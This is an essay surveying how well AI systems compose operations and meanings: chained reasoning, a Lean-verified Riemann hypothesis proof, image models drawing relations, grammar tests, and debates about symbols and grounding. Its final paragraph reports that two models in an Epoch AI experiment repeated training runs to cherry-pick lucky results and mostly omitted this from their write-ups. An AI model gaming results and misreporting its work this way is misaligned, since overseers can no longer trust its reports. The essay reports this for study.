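A learner that has mastered two operations should need little extra practice to combine them. Suppose a network needs 1,000 examples to learn one operation and 2,000 to learn another. If it reuses what it has learned, it should need far fewer than 3,000 further examples to learn to perform one after the other. *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024) reports that transformers trained from scratch on four tasks that combine operations apparently needed more examples to learn the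 combination than to learn all its parts.

Later work suggests that the resources needed grow steeply with the length of the chain. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to chain two, three or four facts without writing out the intermediate steps. The networks could do it, but the number of layers they needed grew in proportion to the number of steps, and the amount of training data grew exponentially. Starting with easier problems reduced the data needed but did not remove the problem.

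A model that writes down its steps avoids most of this. Once it has written "Tesla died at 86", the number goes back in at the first layer, and the model can use all its layers to find element 86. Because it handles one step at a time, it needs to have learned only how to do each step and how to choose the next.

There is a theorem behind this. Imagine five cups in a row, and a list of instructions such as "swap the first and fourth". A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in one pass it can do only a fixed number of things in sequence, however long the list is. Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no transformer can work out in a single pass where all the cups end up for lists of every length. But if it can write the new order after each swap, the task is easy. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that, under certain assumptions about the network's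 design and numerical precision, transformers that may write a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. (Polynomial means growing no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.)

The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The chance of a mistake also still grows with the number of steps, since any step the model writes could be wrong.

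In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple reported that this was happening to models trained to reason in writing. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they gave such models four kinds of puzzle and found that accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, models began to struggle at around eight disks, which take 255 moves, and including the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted mostly by the model Claude Opus, objected that models were cutting long answers short and could write a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks. Lawsen also noticed that the larger versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river, have no solution. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then repeated both tests with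 Gemini 2.5 Pro. It solved river puzzles with as many as 100 pairs of passengers once the researchers used only solvable ones, so the earlier river result came from a mistake in the test. But it still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when it had to produce only a few moves at a time, which showed a real weakness in the models of that time.

Lawsen's 15-disk program is weak evidence of reasoning, because the same program appears in many textbooks. The steps models write out while solving puzzles are more informative. Shojaee and colleagues found that on moderately difficult puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often tried wrong solutions before reaching the right one. On harder puzzles, it tended to stick with an early wrong answer. So even in early 2025, models could often correct themselves, but they rarely did when a problem was too hard for them to recognize their mistakes.

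### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematics is a severe test of long reasoning, because a single invalid step can ruin a proof. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set of exceptions, lie on one line. This puts tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, rather than as an ordinary paper, and it was 17 million lines long. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, judged that this was probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written.

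*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 parts. The hardest part puts an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. Another part shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would break this limit, and a symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left. The limit depends on chains of operations called theta lifts, each turning one highly symmetrical function into another. For numbers up to x, a chain has about √x lifts, or roughly 1,000 when x is a million.

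The next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis was correct, that the code ran without errors and proved exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

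Now suppose Claude had written all 17 million lines in one attempt, with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake in each. The chance of a valid proof would have been

(1 − 0.000001)^17,000,000 ≈ 0.00000004

or about one in 24 million. The proof therefore shows that compounding errors don't prevent a system built around a language model from completing an enormously long chain of reasoning. It doesn't show that the model hardly ever makes mistakes, because anyone working in Lean can test a piece, see that it fails and try again.

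The theorem also required less reasoning than the 17 million lines suggest. On November 25, Luke Sernau, other colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a proof of the same results in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this version also passed every check. Even at this length, if each line had a one-in-10,000 chance of a fatal mistake and no mistakes were corrected, the chance of finishing the proof without one would be about one in 2,000.

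A sceptic could say that Lean deserves the credit. Lean certainly made the result possible in this form, but rejecting invalid steps is a small part of finding a proof. A safe also rejects wrong combinations, and that is no help to someone guessing at a combination with a million digits. Something had to propose steps that were worth checking and fit them into an overall plan. (Whether a model that relies on a proof checker is still purely a neural network is a separate question.)

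It is harder to say how much of the plan was Claude's. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces part of the announcement, in which Alpöge says he chose the two ideas to combine and steered the work to the right setting. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and Claude suggested the chains of length √x. The work also built on a result OpenAI had announced on October 6. Nobody has reported what Claude would have done without an expert to choose the direction, so the proof is better evidence that Claude can carry out a long argument than that it can plan one alone. But new mathematics doesn't always need an expert's guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each.

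Proofs by human mathematicians need checking too. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo attempted to prove the same hypothesis without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had found problems in it.

Lean's guarantee covers only the Lean code. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about another of OpenAI's results, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the accompanying written proof, so checking the Lean proof did not show whether the written one was correct. People are still working out how to put the argument for the Riemann hypothesis into readable form. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of AI models, but it relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

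Most long tasks have nothing like Lean to check them. Tests catch many but not all of the mistakes in a computer program. A mistake in the first month of a five-year business plan may not show until the third year, when a great deal already depends on it. On tasks like that, a model's own ability to notice mistakes matters much more than in formal mathematics, and the Riemann proof is little evidence of how good that ability is.

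## Who did what to whom in sentences and pictures

Researchers can use short phrases to test whether a system combines meanings correctly. "An astronaut riding a horse" and "a horse riding an astronaut" contain the same words and call for the same two figures, so a system can tell them apart only by working out who is riding whom.

### Why the horse is harder

In 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions. One of its best-known pictures showed an astronaut riding a horse. Image models of the time were much worse at drawing a horse riding an astronaut, presumably because their training images included many of people riding horses and hardly any of the reverse.

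Suppose a model ignores word order and draws the most plausible arrangement of whatever the description mentions. If it puts the astronaut on top in 95% of its pictures, it will be right 95% of the time when someone asks for that, and at most 5% of the time when someone asks for the reverse. Whatever the exact numbers, such a model always obeys

P(correct for "A riding B") + P(correct for "B riding A") ≤ 1

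provided that no picture fits both descriptions. Only a model that uses the word order can exceed this limit. A fine picture of an astronaut on a horse is therefore weak evidence that a model understands "riding".

Training probably put little pressure on DALL-E 2 to learn word order. DALL-E 2 relied on CLIP, the network that matches photographs with captions, to make its pictures fit the description. CLIP could pair a photograph of an astronaut on a horse with the right caption just by detecting an astronaut and a horse, since hardly any other caption mentioned both. The robot models that ignored their instructions were in a similar position, because the instructions had added no information during training.

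In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) asked 169 people whether DALL-E 2's pictures matched 75 short descriptions, which covered 15 relations such as "in", "on", "pushing" and "helping". On average, people said that only 22% of the pictures matched. The figure was 87% for "a child touching a bowl" but 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". DALL-E 2 could draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon, which suggests that it had learned how spoons and cups usually look together but very little about "in" and "on".

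Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, tried 14 harder descriptions and generated ten pictures for each. Five descriptions produced at least one completely correct picture, but none produced ten. DALL-E 2 had trouble with numbers and negation as well as relations. When they asked for an oil painting of a couple caught in the rain with no umbrellas, half the pictures included an umbrella.

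Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, repeated Conwell and Ullman's experiment with DALL-E 3, after rewording some of the descriptions. DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2 on every relation. For "in", "on" and "near", people accepted more than 80% of its pictures, compared with less than 40% of DALL-E 2's. But it did significantly worse when the researchers reversed the roles, as in "a rabbit chasing a tiger". Reversal hurt most for "in", "on" and "chasing" and hardly at all for "near" and "touching", where swapping the two things doesn't change the meaning. DALL-E 3 also had trouble with most descriptions that combined two relations.

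Fu and colleagues suspect that reversed scenes are hard because they are rare in the training data. That is plausible, but their direct evidence is thin. They used a language model to estimate how likely each description was, and the estimates had a correlation of only 0.09 with how well the pictures matched the descriptions.

### Matching pictures with captions

A model might understand a relation and still be unable to draw it, so *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests whether models can match existing pictures with captions. It has 400 sets of two pictures and two captions. The captions in each set use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model scores how well each caption fits each picture, and it gets the set right only if both correct pairings score higher than both incorrect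 ones. Random scores would do this one time in six, because there are six ways to choose which two of the four scores are highest. People got 85.5% of the sets right, while the best model got 14.5%, which is below chance.

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argued that this rule hides some of what models know. Suppose a model gives these scores:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
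| Picture 1 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Picture 2 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The model gives the right caption the higher score for each picture, but it fails because it scores caption 2 higher with picture 1 (0.30) than with picture 2 (0.28). If the matching were constrained so that each caption went with a different picture, the model would choose correctly, because the right pairing has a higher total (0.31 + 0.28) than the wrong one (0.30 + 0.27).

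Scored this way, GPT-4.1 rose from 69.75% to 91.38%, which Zhu and colleagues present as the first result above the human level. The comparison is unfair to people because their score comes from the stricter rule, and they saw only one picture and one caption at a time. Guessing gets 50% under the looser rule. Under the original rule, GPT-4.1 was far better than chance but worse than people. Networks built only to match pictures with captions had hardly improved by then. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports 13.25% for a large version of SigLIP 2, a newer network of the same type as CLIP.

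### A three-year bet

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought that slightly better models would soon fix DALL-E 2's failures. A reader called Vitor replied that a real solution seemed "AI-complete", meaning roughly that it would take human-level AI. In June 2022 they bet $100 on it. Alexander gives the terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On June 1, 2025, the best image model would get ten tries at each of five scenes, and Alexander would win if at least one picture was right in every detail for three of them:

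- a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, in stained glass
- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, as an oil painting
- a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail, as digital art
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick, as a 3D render
- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, in pixel art

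Most of these scenes are easy to get wrong in a predictable way. For example, early models put the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox, because it's usually people who wear lipstick.

In September 2022, Alexander claimed in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that pictures from Google's Imagen had won him the bet. Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, had its staff judge the pictures. They accepted only the picture with the cat. The nearest thing to a bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

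| Date | Model | Scenes right | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

The judging was never entirely clear-cut. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four out of five. But GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on its first attempt, and the writer Gwern, the judge both bettors had named, agreed that Alexander had won.

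In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. He noted that the five descriptions had been public for three years, and that developers can train a model on any known set of problems. He asked GPT-4o for a new scene in which one person has a single arm, a dog has five legs and a bear has three heads, while a child carries a donkey and a doctor carries a wheelless bicycle. All four of the model's attempts were wrong. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

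Memorization doesn't explain GPT-4o's success very well, because Marcus also reports that it correctly drew a scene that wasn't in the bet, in which a scientist in a nightclub holds a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top of it. The mistakes he lists in the failed picture are about the number of arms, heads and wheels, not about who is carrying what. Alexander found that GPT-4o couldn't get everything right at once when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven holding a key. He guessed that models would manage such scenes once they could draw part of a picture, check it against the description and continue.

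### What image models still get wrong

In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shared a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. The model also added a road sign that nobody had requested. One picture selected for posting can't show how often the model succeeds, so larger tests are still useful.

GenEval, a common benchmark for this kind of drawing, became too easy for the best models. As *UniEvo-VL* (2026) explains, researchers replaced it with GenEval2, which has 800 descriptions and a vocabulary of 40 objects, 18 attributes and nine relations. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back to Move Forward*, give these scores out of 100 for Alibaba's Qwen-Image and two of Google's models:

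| Model | Objects | Attributes | Positions | Counts | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 99.1 | 85.6 | 60.2 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| Nano Banana | 99.0 | 91.4 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 86.7 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 97.0 | 95.1 | 83.7 | 76.4 | 56.1 |

The models nearly always include the right objects but are much less reliable about their number and position. The low verb score for Nano Banana 2 is surprising. Wang and colleagues cite different papers for the two Google models, so the conditions may have differed.

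Getting everything right in one picture is harder than these scores suggest. GenEval2's overall score uses the geometric mean of the scores for a picture's separate requirements:

(s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

If a picture scores 1 on four requirements and 0.1 on a fifth, the ordinary average is 0.82 but the geometric mean is 0.63. Nano Banana 2 scored 63.4 out of 100 overall. Other benchmarks test far more requirements at once. One description in *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025) specifies 21 relations in one kitchen, including twice as many carrots as apples. A model that got each relation right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would draw the whole kitchen correctly about a third of the time (0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34).

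Checking helps here, as Alexander expected. Wang and colleagues built a system that compares each picture with the list of requirements, edits it, and returns to an earlier version if an edit spoils something. With a newer version of Qwen-Image, it scored 84.3 overall, 12.7 points more than the best rival system using the same image model. That result may be somewhat inflated, because the system chooses its final picture using the same kind of score as the benchmark.

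Some errors still look like a failure to use sentence structure. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) describes a bias in which the order of words in a prompt affects where things appear in the picture, though word order and layout are separate. Further training on flipped examples reduced this bias. Negation is harder to assess because GenEval2 has no separate category for it.

All these scores call for some caution because software usually assigns them. *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) found that GenEval's automatic scores had about zero correlation with people's judgements on a shared sample, and that its own improved method reached only 0.22.

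### A "stubbornly resilient wall"

Working out the structure of a sentence is a similar test for language models. Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, concluded that deep learning had hit a "stubbornly resilient wall" that more computing power alone would not readily overcome. They call the model they tested OpenAI's o3, but it was o3-mini-high, a smaller model set to reason at length. They gave it 26 prompts, then repeated them three times with similar results.

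The model passed a few easy tests, such as counting the letter r in "strawberry", but accepted several sentences that it should have rejected. "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have" sounds fine but has no coherent meaning. "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John" lacks a verb for "the nurse". When the researchers asked for an ungrammatical sentence, the model wrote one that was bizarre but grammatical. When they asked it to sort 24 sentences by acceptability, it put only one of the ten borderline sentences in the borderline group.

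People make some of the same mistakes. Most people at first accept sentences like the one about Beijing, which linguists call comparative illusions, and English speakers often fail to notice the missing verb in sentences like the one about the doctor. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed people's trouble with sentences of this type to limited memory rather than missing competence. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human scores for comparison.

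Some of the researchers' marking is also debatable. The model correctly rejected all 11 ungrammatical sentences in a list of 16, but it also rejected three of the five that they considered grammatical. One of those was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which most readers would probably reject too, because it makes sense only if Saul is a prize, such as a pet or a painting.

The claim about computing power is the weakest part of the study, because it depends on how results change from one model to the next, and Murphy and colleagues tested only one. Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023) compared several in *Large linguistic models*. For the 2025 version, they wrote 30 new problems for each of four tasks and had three graduate students in linguistics mark the answers. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did far better than GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1.

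| Task | o1 | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram both readings of an ambiguous sentence | 63% | 33% |
| Diagram phrases nested inside similar phrases | 87% | about 36% |
| Show where a moved word came from | 93% | 27% |
| Say where a sound change applies in an invented language | 63% | under 14% |

One ambiguous sentence was "Eliza wanted her cast out", which could be about a plaster cast or throwing somebody out. For the last task, the researchers invented 30 miniature languages of 40 words each. In one, sounds like "f" and "s" become longer between two vowels. The model o1 stated this rule correctly, but GPT-3.5 offered seven rules and missed the pattern.

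The researchers also gave o1 the sentence "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented" and asked it to add another clause nested in the same way. It answered, "The worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed was unprecedented." This is hard to read but correct: Nietzsche admired a philosopher, who wrote the prose, which expressed the worldview. Sentences like this almost never occur in ordinary text, so o1 is unlikely to have copied the pattern.

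Murphy and colleagues' results are compatible with this study, although they present them as a challenge to it. Even o1 failed to diagram more than a third of the ambiguous sentences, and a model can analyse many structures correctly and still fail to notice that a verb is missing. Both studies tested models from early 2025 or before, so neither shows where current models fail.

### From a phrase to a person

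Working out the structure of a phrase is different from finding what it refers to. Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) tested the two abilities separately in *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*. They listed six people, said who was whose friend, enemy, parent or child, and asked about phrases such as "Amber's parent's friend". In one version the answer was a formula, friend(parent(amber)), and in the other the person, Felicia. Some prompts used ordinary English, while others replaced the names and relations with arbitrary letters, so the formula became something like x(k(h)).

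People found the right person 83% of the time and wrote the right formula 71% of the time. Five language models showed the opposite pattern, finding the right person 80% of the time and writing the right formula 95% of the time. Evelo and colleagues take this to support the view that language models lack the referential grounding that people acquire by interacting with the world.

The averages make the models look worse at finding people than they were, because the models were tested on phrases with two to five relations and the human participants only on phrases with two. On phrases with two relations, the models found the right person about 90% of the time, more often than the human participants did. They had more trouble with longer phrases, especially those that used arbitrary letters. With five relations and letters, Qwen2.5-32B wrote the right formula 96% of the time but found the right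 person only 25% of the time, not much better than picking one of the six people at random.

Grounding is a poor explanation for this gap. A version of the same Qwen model with extra reasoning training found the right person 78% of the time on those phrases, though that training gave it no contact with the world. The original model had interpreted the phrase correctly but then made mistakes while looking up one relation after another. Evelo and colleagues think the improvement suggests a problem that developers can fix, not a limit of the architecture.

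The o3-mini model, which Murphy and colleagues had run on a higher reasoning setting, was also tested. It wrote the right formula about 96% of the time across all lengths. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model does not represent the basic structure of language, at least for phrases this simple.

### A missing principle or uneven reliability

A system that did not understand how grammar assigns roles would mostly err towards the more familiar arrangement, even in short descriptions. Its success rates for a description and its reverse would add up to no more than 100%. Extra time would help little, because the system could not tell which arrangement was right. A system that understood roles but applied them unreliably would do well on short descriptions in both directions. It would make more errors as the number of things to keep track of increased, and fewer if it worked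 step by step or checked the result.

DALL-E 2 mostly behaved as if it lacked the principle. DALL-E 3 was in between, able to draw many relations but still leaning towards familiar scenes. Newer image models seem to have the principle but apply it unreliably. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports that its model scored 85% on GenEval's tests of position, compared with 34% and 22% for two older models. If those tests ask for each arrangement about as often as its reverse, a model that ignored which object should be on the left could not get much more than half right. The model scored 78% on counting, but counting errors, such as drawing six apples instead of seven, are not mistakes about who did what to whom.

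The results for sentences also fit uneven reliability better. In the study by Evelo and colleagues, models did worse as phrases grew longer, and training in reasoning recovered much of the loss. The prompts used by Murphy and colleagues can't distinguish the two explanations, because most constructions appeared in only one prompt, with no easier or reversed version for comparison.

Verbs in pictures are the least settled case. Nano Banana 2's score of 56 could come from how the benchmark grades pictures, trouble drawing certain actions, or a remaining tendency to give each figure its usual role. Researchers could find out by choosing figures with no usual roles, such as a monkey and an iguana, asking for each action a hundred times in both directions, and counting how many of the wrong pictures reverse the roles.

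## Whether progress needed the predicted breakthroughs

By late 2026, AI systems could do many things that critics had expected to require new ideas about symbols or meaning. Developers might have found those ideas or worked around the problems, or the problems might never have been barriers to performance. To tell which, we need to know what the critics expected and what developers added.

### Who expected a breakthrough

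The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the obstacle the "barrier of meaning", borrowing the phrase from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota. In *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (2018), an opinion piece for The New York Times, she predicted that the latest forecasts of imminent human-level AI would fall short, as earlier ones had, because AI systems did not understand the situations people experience. *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (Mitchell, 2020) described the barrier as a belief that humans "actually understand" what they encounter, while even the most advanced AI lacked a humanlike understanding of the concepts people tried to teach it.

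This idea conflates the meaning claim, the cognitive-model claim and the capability claim. Only the capability claim can be tested against events, and Mitchell's prediction has held so far in the sense that no system matches people in every area. But the prediction is so general that it gives little indication of which tasks AI should still be unable to do.

In 2022 Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that by 2029 AI would manage no more than two of five tasks: following a film, following a novel, cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and translating written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would not manage eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Neither deadline has passed. Both bets concern what AI can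 do, not how it works, so Marcus could lose them to the kind of hybrid system he recommends.

Another of Marcus's judgements has already proved wrong. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast rapid progress in mathematics. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Sixteen months later, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

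Many others shared Marcus's view. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, until about 2054. Todd, who expects faster AI progress than most, had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%. He suspected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, which is a mild version of the worry that models only interpolate between familiar examples.

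The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked more directly about missing ideas. It surveyed 475 people, two-thirds of them academics, for a report on the future of the field. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How likely is scaling up current AI approaches to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI)? | 76% "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
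| What minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques does human-level reasoning require? | 61.8% said at least half, including 24.8% who said at least three-quarters; 38.2% said a quarter or less |
| Is embodiment important for the future of AI research? | 43% agreed and 32% strongly agreed |

People most often quote the 76% figure, which The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* also reports. It shows widespread doubt but not agreement about what is missing. Fortune (2025) quotes Yann LeCun alongside the survey as saying that scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI. LeCun wants machines to learn from video, but someone who wants explicit rules could have given the same survey answer as someone who shares his view. The question is also hard to score because developers were just starting to train models to reason at length, and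 respondents may have disagreed about whether that counted as scaling up or as a new approach.

The answers about symbols come closer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's position. But only slightly more than 55% of the sample answered the questions on reasoning, so the 61.8% is about a third of everyone surveyed, and many of those who answered presumably did so because they work on the topic. It is also unclear what "50% symbolic" means. If a model writes for an hour and then runs a program for one second, the system could be neural for most of that time but still depend entirely on symbols for its answer. Only 23.7% of the same group said that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning.

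### Symbols in the toolbox

A defender of symbols can accept everything AI did in 2026 and argue that it proves the critics right. When a chatbot analyses a large spreadsheet, it usually writes a program and has a code interpreter run it. The interpreter is a symbol system in Harnad's strict sense. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with a search through possible sequences of moves. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis went through a proof checker. In each case, engineers gave a network the exact, rule-governed processing that Fodor, Pylyshyn and Marcus had said it lacked.

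Symbol systems also help during training, often by checking a model's output. Developers reward models for programs that pass tests and for answers that a computer can verify. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to this kind of training, which is harder to use where success is less well defined. Progress has therefore been fastest where explicit rules could guide the network, much as an advocate of hybrids would expect. Marcus said in 2018 that developers would have to supplement deep learning with other techniques, and the developers of the strongest systems did so.

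This reply is weak because using symbols differs from being built out of them. An accountant using a spreadsheet is also a hybrid system, but nobody infers that her brain needed a designer to build in rules and variables. Fodor, Pylyshyn and Marcus were criticizing what happens inside a network, and adding an interpreter outside it doesn't change that.

An interpreter also can't supply the ability to combine parts that networks supposedly lacked. It runs a program exactly, but the network has to write the program first. That requires combining familiar commands in a new order, keeping track of what each variable holds, and making the parts fit together. A network that couldn't do this would write useless programs.

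Researchers can measure what the symbolic parts contribute by removing them. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its model o4-mini, without any tools, correctly answered 92.7% of the questions on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for school students. When the model could run Python code, OpenAI reported a score of 99.5%. The interpreter removed most of the remaining errors, but the model could already do most of the exam without it.

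The International Mathematical Olympiad offers a less controlled comparison. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard with AlphaProof, which wrote its proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2, which included a symbolic reasoning engine. People had to translate the problems into formal language first. In 2025 both Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical English. The 2025 results show that AI systems didn't need formal tools while solving problems of that difficulty, but not that Lean was a hindrance, since the newer systems also had another year of research behind them.

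Removing the checker from training hurts performance far more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that could predict text and trained it mainly by rewarding correct final answers, with no worked solutions to copy. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71%. The hybrid reply is therefore right that automatic checking mattered a great deal. But the checker's feedback was little more than whether the answer was right, and it didn't include the rules of algebra. The model learned its procedures, whatever they were, through training.

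Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point about language in a 2018 lecture quoted in Robert Wright's book *The God Test* (excerpted in Fortune, 2026). Researchers had once expected to have to build the link between words and meanings into a machine. Hinton said it worked better to start with a system that had no linguistic knowledge. The trained system had plenty, he added, but "it wasn't put in by people".

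The hybrid reply therefore succeeds in defending the claim that symbol systems make AI more reliable, and the most demanding results of 2026 depended on them. It fails to defend the claim that designers had to build variables and rules into a network before it could combine parts. Building them in was the breakthrough that the systematicity argument seemed to require.

### What counts as contact with the world

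Believers in grounding can make a similar argument. Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained only to predict text, and developers have since added images, human feedback, tools and rewards for verified results. These additions may have improved the models by grounding them.

For images and human feedback, the available comparisons give this little support on verbal tasks. Training on pictures barely helped in the study of bodily knowledge by Yang and colleagues. OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after training on human feedback in 2023, using multiple-choice questions from a range of exams. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Feedback made the model much more pleasant to use, but most of what the exams measured had come from predicting text. (The model's pretraining may have included some images, so this comparison isolates the feedback and not text alone.)

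Rewards for verified results had a much larger effect, as DeepSeek's experiment shows, and there is a reasonable case for calling them grounding. Whether a program crashes depends on what happens when a computer runs it, not on how anyone describes it. A model that learns to program from such failures is at least learning from its mistakes, as Harnad required.

But this is very different from what most advocates of grounding proposed. Harnad wanted to build meaning up from the senses, and LeCun wants models to learn from video. A model that practises algebra does so without sight or touch. In 2025, AAAI's chapter on embodied AI still maintained that text lacks the mundane knowledge people take for granted, and that an embodied agent can get this common sense only from interaction. LeCun's failed prediction about the object on the table rested on the same assumption. Feedback turned out to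 matter a great deal for difficult reasoning, but sensory experience has so far mattered mainly for systems that have to sense or move things, such as robots.

Progress required some new ideas, such as the transformer and training models to reason on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. Neither included a theory of how symbols get their meaning or how minds combine thoughts.

### The record in late 2026

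The gains have been largest in mathematics. FrontierMath, compiled by the research group Epoch AI, is a collection of very difficult problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Todd reports that the best AI score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. He had predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030.

Software has followed a similar path. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for the tasks the model can complete with a given reliability. Most forecasters on a panel that Todd joined expected a horizon of three hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

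AI models do much worse on work that can't be marked automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between tasks with verifiable answers and open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced.

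Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment in which Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to each of two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The models had to invent a better method of post-training without internet access. Epoch compared their methods with one from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Sol's method at first seemed to achieve 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and correcting for time reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

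Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones. In its working, Fable 5 described the repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It barely mentioned this practice in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention it at all.

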